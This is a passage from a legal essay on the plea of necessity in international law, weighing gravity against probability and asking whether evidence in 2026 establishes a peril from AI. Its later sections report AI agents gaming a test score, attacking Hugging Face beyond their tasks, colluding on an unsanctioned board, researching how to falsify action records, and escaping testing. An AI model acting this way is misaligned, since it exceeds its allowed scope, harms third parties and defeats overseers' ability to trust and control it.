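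Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not establish a grave and imminent peril under Article 25. The proposed duty arises when a threat is plausible or reasonably foreseeable, but a plea of necessity requires evidence that clearly establishes the peril. A government could be obliged to inspect AI laboratories because it did not yet know whether they were dangerous, and that obligation would show only that the risk was worth investigating.

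The duty would also let a state choose among lawful measures, such as licensing developers at home, requiring safety tests or negotiating with other governments. If the state seized a foreign company's data centre in breach of an investment treaty, it could not use the duty to regulate to show that it had to choose that measure. And if it had ignored the duty for years, that could weaken its plea, because its failure to supervise developers might count as contributing to the situation.

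Carrying out the duty could still help a later plea. A government that had assessed the systems under its control would have better evidence than one relying on general warnings, and that evidence might be enough to establish a peril. It might also show that the danger was smaller than the government had feared.

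## Gravity: how severe the harm must be, and whether severity offsets low probability

The precautionary principle covers only serious or irreversible damage, so even its supporters do not want to excuse breaches meant to prevent minor harms. Article 25 sets a similar limit by requiring that the peril be "grave". Neither the International Court of Justice nor the ILC has defined that word, and Manton finds that tribunals tend to merge gravity with the question of whether the threatened interest is essential.

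A threat to an essential interest can be trivial. Safe drinking water is essential to any country, but a week of cloudy tap water is not a grave peril. A state with evidence of only a small chance of harm may also argue that the harm would be enormous enough to offset the low probability.

### A debt of six million francs

The oldest useful ruling is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Russian Claim for Interest on Indemnities* (1912), usually known as the Russian Indemnity case. After its war with Russia in 1877–78, the Ottoman Empire promised to compensate Russian subjects for their wartime losses. A commission at the Russian embassy in Constantinople valued these losses at 6,186,543 francs. The Ottoman Empire took more than twenty years to pay, and Russia then demanded interest, which the claimants calculated at about twenty million francs.

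Turkey pleaded force majeure because of its financial difficulties. The International Law Commission rightly considers this plea closer to necessity, since paying would have been difficult for Turkey but possible.

The arbitrators accepted that Turkey's finances had been in very serious trouble between 1881 and 1902. It had faced wars and insurrections, and foreigners controlled part of its revenue. But in the same period it had apparently borrowed on good terms and paid off much of its public debt. The arbitrators thought it would "clearly be exaggeration" to claim that paying about six million francs would have endangered the empire's existence or seriously compromised its internal or external situation. The whole debt to the claimants was smaller than one of the yearly instalments of about eight million francs that Turkey had agreed in 1882 to pay Russia for a separate war indemnity.

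The arbitrators asked how much worse Turkey's crisis would have become if Turkey had kept its promise, not how bad the crisis was. That is the right comparison, because otherwise a country in the middle of a catastrophe could excuse almost any breach, including ones that did nothing to relieve it. Manton similarly concludes that Turkey had an essential interest in economic stability but could not reasonably claim that withholding such a small sum protected that interest from a grave peril.

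The case gives less guidance on how severe the harm must be. The ILC's commentary attributes to the tribunal the view that performing the obligation must be "self-destructive" for the state. But that word came from Russia, which had conceded that a treaty obligation might give way in such a case, and the arbitrators were quoting the concession. Their own reasoning also mentioned serious harm to the Ottoman Empire's internal or external situation, which a state could survive. They did not have to choose between the two standards because paying the debt would not have caused either kind of harm.

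Turkey won the case anyway. The arbitrators held that Russia had given up its claim to interest because its embassy had, for about a decade, described the unpaid principal as the whole remaining balance.

### Argentina's crisis before four tribunals

Almost a century later, several tribunals had to judge the gravity of the same crisis. In December 2001 the Argentine government restricted withdrawals from bank accounts, and the president resigned after riots in which 28 people died. Argentina stopped paying its foreign debt. The peso, which the government had fixed at one to the dollar, fell to almost four to the dollar by the following June. Argentina converted the dollar-based charges of its privatised gas companies into pesos and froze them. American shareholders in those companies brought claims under an investment treaty between Argentina and the United States, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

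In 2005, the tribunal in the case brought by CMS, which owned part of a gas pipeline company, called the crisis severe but held that it had not led to "total economic and social collapse". It also observed that other countries in economic crises had renegotiated or postponed their obligations without abandoning them. The tribunal awarded CMS US$133.2 million, according to *CMS v. Argentina*, a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. In 2007, the tribunals in the Enron and Sempra cases applied a similarly strict standard. According to Manton, they rejected the plea because the crisis had not threatened the "very existence of the State and its independence".

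The LG&E case, also about gas and under the same treaty, came between these rulings. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, administered the case. In the *Decision on Liability* (ICSID, 2006), the tribunal excused Argentina for more than a year between 2001 and 2003. Manton quotes the tribunal as holding that essential interests are not limited to those that concern the state's existence. *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration* (Reinisch, 2006) explains that the tribunal considered both the general law of necessity and an emergency clause in the treaty.

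The different results are hard to attribute to who was judging, because the panels overlapped. Francisco Rezek sat on both the CMS and LG&E tribunals, and Albert Jan van den Berg sat on both LG&E and Enron. The overlap also weakens the apparent majority of three to one, because Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over CMS, Enron and Sempra.

The LG&E tribunal took the better view, that harm can be severe enough without threatening the state's existence. Roberto Ago's examples of essential interests, written for the ILC's 1980 draft, included keeping basic services running, maintaining internal peace and preserving the environment of part of a state's territory. A state can lose any of these and still exist. The ILC also discusses the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill as an example of necessity, although oil on the beaches of Cornwall did not threaten the United Kingdom's existence.

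The CMS tribunal also came close to confusing a peril with damage. It accepted that the situation justified government action to prevent total economic collapse, then counted the absence of such a collapse against Argentina. But a peril is a harm that has not yet happened. If the emergency measures helped save the economy, the tribunal was penalising Argentina for their success. It should have asked how bad the threatened harm looked when the government acted.

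That might not have changed the result, because the CMS tribunal also found that Argentina had other options and that its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In 2010, review committees annulled the Sempra award and the Enron tribunal's rejection of necessity, but not because either tribunal had set the severity threshold too high. The disagreement about severity therefore remains unresolved.

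A fifth tribunal expressed the more lenient view most clearly. It heard a claim by Continental Casualty, an American insurer whose local subsidiary had lost money when Argentina converted dollar assets into pesos. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* lists the facts that impressed the tribunal, including that more than half the population had fallen below the poverty line and that several presidents had resigned in quick succession. The tribunal held that a government need not wait for "total collapse" before it protects its essential security interests, because protection would then come too late.

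The tribunal, however, was applying the treaty's emergency clause, not Article 25. The clause permits measures "necessary" for public order or essential security and does not mention a grave and imminent peril. A state pleading necessity under general law could use the tribunal's reasoning but could not cite the ruling as a decision on Article 25. The reasoning seems to carry over, because an excuse available only after the essential interest had been lost could not protect it.

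Some harms are clearly too small or of the wrong kind. In *Von Pezold v Zimbabwe* (2015), which Manton discusses, settlers and war veterans had invaded privately owned farms. The tribunal found that the invasions did not threaten the whole country. Only the political survival of the president and his government was at stake, because they depended on the invaders' support. By contrast, a tribunal in another Argentine case regarded water and sewage services for nearly ten million people in and around Buenos Aires as an essential interest. A long breakdown of those services would presumably be a grave peril, though a brief interruption might not be.

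Judges may be reluctant to define the required severity more precisely than this. Manton points to the European Court of Human Rights, which lets states suspend some rights in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation". When he wrote in 2016, the court had never rejected a government's claim to face such an emergency. It concentrated on whether the government's measures went too far, which is easier for outsiders to assess.

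A disaster that would kill millions of people would be grave even by the standard of the Enron and Sempra tribunals, so the exact threshold for gravity matters much less there than it does for a debt crisis or a polluted river. A state that feared such a disaster would mainly have difficulty showing that the disaster was probable enough.

### Separate minimum conditions

Turkey's plea and Hungary's failed for opposite reasons. Turkey could be quite sure that paying the debt would cost it about six million francs, but the loss was not grave. Hungary feared for its capital's drinking water but could not show that the harm was coming. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's perils "without prejudging their possible gravity". If more severe harm could make up for weaker proof, the Court would have had to assess how severe the harm might be before deciding whether the proof was sufficient.

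The Court was therefore applying a threshold test, in which a state must meet the minimum for every condition and cannot make up for falling short on one by far exceeding another. Some universities similarly reject applicants who fail a compulsory language exam, even if they excel at mathematics.

A different approach is to calculate expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. The expected harm is 80 million deaths, 800 times as many as in a disaster that is certain to kill 100,000 people. The table adds a danger with a very small probability.

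| Danger | Chance that it happens | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Under a certainty threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely global catastrophe | 1 per cent | 8 billion | 80 million | Fails |
| Certain regional disaster | 100 per cent | 100,000 | 100,000 | Passes |
| Far-fetched global catastrophe | One in a billion | 8 billion | 8 | Fails |

Under the Court's exception for distant perils, a state could break a treaty to prevent the regional disaster but not the unlikely global one, assuming it met the other conditions in both cases. A plea based on the global catastrophe would probably fail even if there were a 1 per cent chance of it happening next week, since the Court said that imminence goes far beyond possibility. Most people would find this hard to accept. A health minister who could prevent only one of the two dangers would have good reason to choose the global one.

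Gravity has another function in Article 25. The ILC explains that the interest a state relies on must outweigh all other considerations, on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests. A state trying to save a city could therefore impose a greater loss on its treaty partner than a state trying to save a harvest. But this comparison is an additional requirement, so it does not help a state that has failed to establish a grave and imminent peril.

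### Oil spills and seditious speech

Some legal rules do make probability part of a calculation. Under Article V of the 1969 convention on oil pollution at sea, a coastal state's measures against a damaged foreign ship must be proportionate to the damage the state has suffered or faces. Whether they are proportionate depends on the "extent and probability of imminent damage if those measures are not taken", the chance that the measures will work, and the damage the measures may cause.

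A coastal state might be justified in burning a stranded oil tanker that is almost certain to break up. If the same tanker had only a one-in-five chance of breaking up, the state might be justified only in pumping out the oil. But if it carried ten times as much oil, harsher measures might become proportionate despite the lower probability.

This trade-off is limited, though, because the state must first satisfy Article I. That article requires a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution after an accident at sea, and the danger must be one that may reasonably be expected to have major harmful consequences. Once the state has met these conditions, the expected damage helps determine how far it may go. Even so, "reasonably be expected" is a much milder standard than "certain and inevitable".

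The convention also depends on consent, since the countries that joined it agreed beforehand that others could interfere with their ships in this way. A coastal state that goes further than is reasonably necessary must pay for the damage. A state pleading necessity usually has no prior consent from the state it harms.

The United States Supreme Court went further in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. In earlier cases, judges had asked whether speech created a "clear and present danger". Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted a formula from Learned Hand, a judge on the lower court, under which judges were to ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction.

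Under this formula, a grave enough evil can offset a low probability. Vinson reasoned that a government need not wait until a coup is about to begin, and that it could punish the conspirators even if their attempt was bound to fail. Justice William Douglas replied in dissent that the prosecution had offered no evidence of an immediate danger and that American communists had very little political support.

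Hand had used similar arithmetic in 1947 to decide when the owner of a barge had been careless. Roughly, an owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. The barge owner both does the calculation and pays for the precaution, whereas in *Dennis* the government did the calculation and other people went to prison. A plea of necessity is more like *Dennis*, because another state bears the loss, at least at first.

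The formula did not last as the test for political speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker meant to incite imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. Each condition again had to be met separately. American constitutional law does not govern the law of necessity, but this history shows how trading severity against probability can go wrong. When the feared harm is the violent overthrow of the government, even a heavy discount for improbability leaves a large expected harm, so the evidence of danger hardly affects the result.

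### The argument for a trade-off

A state that wanted gravity to offset a low probability could argue as follows.

1. A peril is a risk of harm, not the harm itself.
2. How serious a risk is depends on both the size of the harm and its probability.
3. A modest chance of an extreme harm can therefore be a "grave peril".
4. Necessity exists so that a state can avoid a greater evil by committing a lesser one.
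5. A test that excludes all improbable harms, however large, will sometimes make states accept the greater evil.

The first step comes from the Court's reasoning. The next is how insurers and engineers ordinarily think, although there are ways to combine severity and probability other than multiplying them. A government might reasonably give human extinction more weight than multiplication would give it, because nobody would be left to rebuild. It might also give less weight to a probability it did not trust.

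The third step is weak as an interpretation of existing law. Even if a small chance of extinction counts as a grave peril, the peril must also be imminent, and for distant harms the Court tied imminence to certainty. Even Judge Herczegh's definition of a grave peril required both a strong likelihood of harm and very extensive damage, so more of one could not make up for a lack of the other.

The idea of a lesser evil has academic support. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, notes that Article 25 resembles the defence in many national legal systems that excuses someone who breaks the law to avoid a worse harm. He wants states and tribunals to weigh the competing interests openly, which they cannot do properly if they ignore how bad an unlikely outcome would be. But he also doubts whether such a defence is wise in a legal system without reliable equivalents of national courts and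 legislatures. A government that breaks a treaty may never have to justify its decision to a judge.

The comparison between the two disasters shows that the last step is true, but this does not settle the argument, because any fixed rule gives the wrong answer in some cases. A trade-off is better only if governments using it would make fewer or less dangerous mistakes than they would under a fixed rule.

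### Invented probabilities

The first difficulty is that, however low the probability, anyone can imagine a harm large enough to offset it. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger promises a passer-by an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. The passer-by thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can always offset that doubt by promising more.

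Governments could do the same. Suppose one has agreed to help pay for a foreign particle accelerator and now regrets the expense. It claims the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth. Physicists consider the claim baseless, but nobody can prove that the probability is exactly zero, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If expected harm were enough, the government could stop paying.

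This problem arises even when the danger is real, if the breach would barely reduce it. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a breach that reduced its probability from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Nobody could measure such a small reduction, yet it would seem to justify breaking almost any treaty. Under a pure trade-off, a state would only have to describe a plausible way its breach might help prevent human extinction.

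One reply is to set a minimum probability below which gravity does not count. With a minimum of 1 per cent, the accelerator claim would fail no matter how many people lived on the planet. The state should also have to show that its breach would meaningfully reduce the risk, which would deal with the case of the missing ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

Any minimum probability would be somewhat arbitrary. It seems odd that a 1.1 per cent chance of extinction might count and a 0.9 per cent chance might not. The law accepts such lines elsewhere, for example in voting ages and speed limits, because a clear line is sometimes better than arguing every case afresh. A more practical worry is that states would define their dangers so as to meet the minimum. Five separate dangers with a 0.3 per cent chance each would all fall below a 1 per cent minimum, but a government that described them as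 one danger would get a total of about 1.5 per cent. A court would have to let the state add up only the risks that the same breach would reduce.

A minimum probability is also useless if a state can invent a number just above it. The state would have to support its estimate with good evidence, such as long records or a model that other experts had tested. The ILC's standard, under which the evidence must clearly establish the peril, could supply this requirement. Greater severity would then lower the probability required, but not the quality of evidence needed to support the estimate.

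### Rival states with the same argument

Letting severity offset low probability might also excuse two states whose breaches make each other's position worse. Suppose a treaty limits both missile defences and warheads. One party estimates a 1 per cent chance that its rival will attack and kill 100 million people, so it builds forbidden interceptors. The rival fears that the other party now feels safe enough to strike first. It estimates that the interceptors have added one percentage point to the chance of an attack that would kill 100 million of its own people, so it builds forbidden warheads.

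Each government can cite a million expected deaths, and each may be sincere. But the treaty has collapsed, and war has probably become more likely. Under a certainty threshold, both governments would have had to comply with the treaty.

Supporters of a trade-off could answer that the calculation was incomplete, because a state should also count the danger that its breach creates for others, including the likely response. As with precaution, the same standard should apply to both sides. If a small chance of catastrophe is enough to establish a peril, it should also be enough to show that the breach endangers others. The first state's plea might then fail, because its interceptors created about as much risk as they removed.

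This answer works well for a court that reviews the dispute afterward with evidence from both sides. It is less reassuring when governments must decide whether to act, because each understands its own fears better than its rival's. The problem grows with the number of states. If nearly 200 governments estimate the same danger and any of them may act alone, the first to act will probably be the one with the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too high.

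A duty to consult before acting would help. A government that had to show its estimate to others might find that theirs were far lower, and it would have to explain the difference. If there was no time to consult, a court could at least compare the government's estimate with those independent experts made at the time.

### Estimates of rare events

Rare events are hard to estimate even for people with no reason to exaggerate. Suppose a type of dam failure has not happened in a hundred years of records. The chance of a century without one would be about 37 per cent if the true risk were 1 per cent a year, and about 90 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. The records fit the lower figure better but do not rule out the higher one, which would make the expected harm ten times greater. For an event that could happen only once, such as human extinction, there are no records of past cases.

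Models can fill the gap, but they may be wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times what the model predicts. Almost all of the estimated risk comes from a guess about how often modellers make mistakes.

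The same point can favour caution, since a reassuring model may also be wrong, so it does not justify ignoring small risks. It does weigh against excusing a breach because of an estimate that could easily change a thousandfold when somebody checks the assumptions. Such errors are usually less extreme for probabilities above a minimum such as 1 per cent, which is a further reason to require a minimum probability.

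A minimum probability of 1 per cent would not rule out false alarms. Astronomers once gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, though they no longer consider it a threat. The estimate was sound given the few observations available. But a state that had broken a treaty because of it would have harmed its treaty partner needlessly, since a little more observation would have shown that the danger was not real.

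A limited trade-off could take account of this by matching the breach to the evidence, as the oil pollution convention does. A government facing a 2 per cent chance of an immense disaster might briefly delay a payment or withhold some data it had promised to share, but it would need a much higher probability before it could destroy another country's property. Small, reversible breaches do less damage if the estimate is wrong, and the state could offer to pay for any losses.

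A trade-off between severity and probability would avoid the worst results of the *Dennis* formula if it required a minimum probability, good evidence and limits on the breach. It would also treat the 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths more sensibly than a certainty threshold does. But such a scheme is hard to find in Article 25 as it stands. A court could read "sufficiently certain" as requiring less certainty when the harm is greater, but nothing else in the 1997 judgment supports that reading, and the Court's decision to leave gravity open weighs against it.

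Governments could create the rule by treaty, as they did for oil pollution. They could specify the type of catastrophe, the minimum probability, who makes the estimate and which measures a state may take. The states that might suffer from a mistaken estimate would then have agreed to the risk in advance.

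## Whether the evidence establishes a peril from AI

A state that broke a treaty because of catastrophic AI risk would probably argue as follows.

1. AI may cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or human extinction.
2. The evidence available when the state acts establishes this possibility as a peril.
3. The peril is grave.
4. The peril is imminent.
5. The law may therefore excuse the state's breach, if the state also meets the other conditions of Article 25.

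Few people would dispute the opening premise, since it claims only a possibility. Druzin and colleagues write that people generally agree the risk of extinction is above zero. Showing that the evidence establishes a peril is much harder, because the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that neither uncertainty alone nor apprehension is enough.

Suppose a government closes a foreign company's data centre in December 2026, in breach of an investment treaty, and says it did so to help prevent a catastrophe from AI. A court would judge the plea by the evidence reasonably available that month. That evidence consists of surveys, personal estimates, tests, a few incidents and official reviews, which do not all prove the same thing.

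### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, the group invited around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues to take the 2023 survey, and the invitation did not mention risk. It received 2,778 responses and puts the response rate at 15 per cent.

One version of the survey's main question asked how probable it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Across all three versions, the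 medians were 5 or 10 per cent.

A state that pleads mass death as the peril may not be able to rely on the whole 5 per cent, because "disempowerment" could describe a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions. Others suspect that worried researchers were more willing to respond. AI Impacts answers that suspicion well by pointing out that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 per cent. But this also makes the figure less useful as proof of a peril, because if people who have hardly considered a danger give the same typical answer as everyone else, the answer probably does not come from studying it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly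 found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more recent survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It surveyed members of the public, "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) and a standing panel of AI experts. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, those figures rise to 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

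The state could reasonably rely more on the higher figures. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers are confident will stay beyond AI for long. Still, even at 10 per cent by 2100, the median expert does not expect such a catastrophe.

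Some estimates look more alarming because they count harms other than deaths. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports a study in which 272 experts considered 24 areas of AI risk and saw more than a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years in 18 of them. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed over a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, so a financial crash could qualify without killing anyone.

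*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This does not establish that they considered catastrophe likely, because someone might also favour slowing or stopping development if even a small chance of catastrophe seemed intolerable.

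A team at University College London asked a more open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and heard from over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts points out that the survey's response rate was only 4 per cent. The two results are compatible anyway, because a researcher can worry most about disinformation and still see a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The London team adds that the value of such opinions does not lie in their predictive power.

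Whether an averaged opinion can establish a peril depends on what the respondents have examined. If a thousand engineers had inspected the same dam and their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of collapse, a court would have strong evidence of a risk. If none of them had seen the dam, and nobody had ever built one like it, the same median would mostly reflect professional unease. AI researchers fall between these two cases because they know today's systems well but have never seen the future systems they are asked about. AI Impacts itself treats the forecasts as rough estimates that should usually prompt urgent further analysis before anyone acts on the exact numbers. It also argues, fairly, that the forecasts are worth collecting because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

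Averages can also hide a disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older exercise in which 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger worked together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. The midpoint, about 10 per cent, does not represent either group's view.

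### Personal estimates and the sceptics

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that Hubinger thought Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control. But he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* of that month.

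These two judgments are consistent, because the danger Hubinger fears comes from systems that companies have not yet built. That alone need not defeat a plea of necessity. Nobody had built the Nagymaros dam by 1989 either, and the Court did not reject Hungary's fears for that reason. But the state would have to prove what the future systems would do, and Hubinger gives no method for his number that a judge could check.

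Other insiders have given similar estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10 per cent or more and called it "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

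A court would take such warnings seriously because these people know the technology and mostly work for companies that profit from it. But the warnings might also serve those companies' interests. Axios notes that many people read Hubinger's post as marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, though it adds that leading researchers have held similar views for years. A more basic difficulty is that, according to Axios, a 10 per cent estimate can be shorthand inside a laboratory for "enormous uncertainty", in which case the speaker does not know the chance.

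*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of AI risk that range from below 0.01 per cent, from the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Part of the spread comes from definitions, since some people are estimating the chance of extinction and others the chance of any permanent loss of human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean either or neither. But differences of wording can hardly explain why the highest estimate is about ten thousand times the lowest.

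The sceptics give reasons for their low estimates, and one is the field's history. AI researchers made grand promises in earlier decades, failed to keep them, and lost funding and respect in the "AI winters" that followed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces academics' dislike of speculative forecasts to that experience. That history was a stronger reason for doubt when AI could do less. It is now a much better reason to be cautious about any particular prediction than to predict confidently that nothing will go wrong.

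Many researchers also reject the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that people cannot keep up. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over whether this can happen, when it might, and how dangerous it would be. Without an explosion, people would have more time to notice and correct failures, so someone who doubts it will happen has good reason to give a lower estimate.

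In a related argument about death tolls, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That is plausible for dangers that grow gradually, but less reassuring for a system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

Under the ILC's commentary, disagreement among experts does not defeat a plea of necessity. But the state may not rely on Yampolskiy's estimate and ignore LeCun's, and the company that owned the data centre may not do the reverse.

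### Tests and the break-in at Hugging Face

Tests are better evidence than opinions in that other people can repeat them. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the main international review of AI safety, said in early 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists what had changed, including early signs of deception, cheating and "situational awareness", a model's grasp of its own circumstances. Bengio described this as the beginning of empirical evidence.

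A test shows what a model does under conditions the tester chose. If a model deceives its supervisor in a fictional office, engineers know that it can deceive and sometimes will. They do not yet know how often it would do so in ordinary use, or whether anything terrible would follow. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A sceptic can therefore no longer rely on a clean test record alone, but the state can't treat that record as evidence of danger either.

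In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during an OpenAI test of how well the agents could exploit software flaws. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The independent evaluator METR investigated afterwards, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them then took part in the attack.

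Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. They joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and they researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. They were also wrong about the scoring. METR's understanding is that a simpler cheat, which the agents had found within hours, would have worked.

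A court would want to know the investigation's limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that, apart from exceptions it notes, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

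The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic models, like OpenAI's, had escaped internal testing and hacked companies that summer.

The July attack is the state's best evidence. It happened outside a laboratory exercise, to a company that had not consented. The agents went beyond their instructions, cooperated without permission and tried to hide what they had done, all of which a loss of control would also involve. Before then, a sceptic could say that such behaviour appeared only in scenarios that researchers had designed to provoke it.

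A great deal more would have had to go wrong at Hugging Face to cause mass death. This makes the incident weaker evidence than a near miss between two aircraft, which investigators treat as evidence of a route to a collision because very little more would have had to go wrong. The agents were pursuing a passing score, and METR's findings do not suggest that they were trying to hurt anyone or could have killed large numbers of people. Their activity declined after many of their runs ended. The incident is therefore evidence for the early steps of a route to catastrophe, but the later steps still rest on argument and opinion.

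An incident also does not show how likely such behavior is, because estimating that requires knowing how many comparable runs passed without trouble. Even a known rate might not apply to future systems, which may be both more capable and better guarded.

### The international review

A court would probably look for an official summary of the science before it weighed the opinions of individual experts. For AI, the closest equivalent to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessments is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which appeared in February with contributions from 100 experts.

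The review describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It finds that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks, although they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. This finding does not help the state's case. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the review also cautions that experts differ widely about how likely these scenarios are.

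The state could answer that the review is ten months old and predates the attack on Hugging Face. That is a reason to read the review carefully, but the attack does not clearly contradict it. The agents evaded some of OpenAI's restrictions for several days, which is different from people having no way to regain control. An updated review would be stronger evidence, as would a government's own tests of the systems running in the data centre it closed.

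The review also covers deliberate misuse. According to Transformer, it emphasises that AI's growing scientific abilities have increased the threat of new biological weapons. A state relying on this danger would have to show that somebody is likely to want such a weapon, get enough help from AI, and overcome the remaining practical obstacles. It would not have to prove that AI systems will escape control.

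The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies Coxon's resignation and the related warnings as a "hazard" because no harm has yet occurred. This resembles the legal distinction between peril and damage. The entry's text is AI-generated, so it deserves little weight. The classification would not help the state much in any case, because it requires only a plausible risk of future harm, not the evidence needed to establish a peril.

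### Choices that developers and governments have yet to make

Much of the danger from AI is contingent, as the harm at Nagymaros was while the operating rules were unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four possible futures in which the risk differs greatly, even though Barnett and Scher are among the most pessimistic writers on the subject. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, and they think losing control of it would likely result in human extinction.

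They rate the risk of losing control as high if governments continue to regulate lightly or if the United States races to dominate AI through a national project. They rate it as middling if rival countries hold one another back with threats of sabotage, and as low if countries build the means to stop dangerous development and then use them. A company that had lost its data centre could cite these ratings against the state, because even the people most convinced of the danger think governments can still avoid it.

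The state could reasonably reply that a court should consider what the people in charge are likely to decide, and that leading AI companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive work.

There is also evidence that they would find it hard to stop. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

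Other evidence suggests that governments may intervene. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Barnett and Scher themselves doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to intervene as AI becomes more important to armies and economies, though they do not assume that this will make AI safer. Still, a forecast that governments will do nothing useful for decades has much weaker support than a forecast that companies will keep building AI next year.

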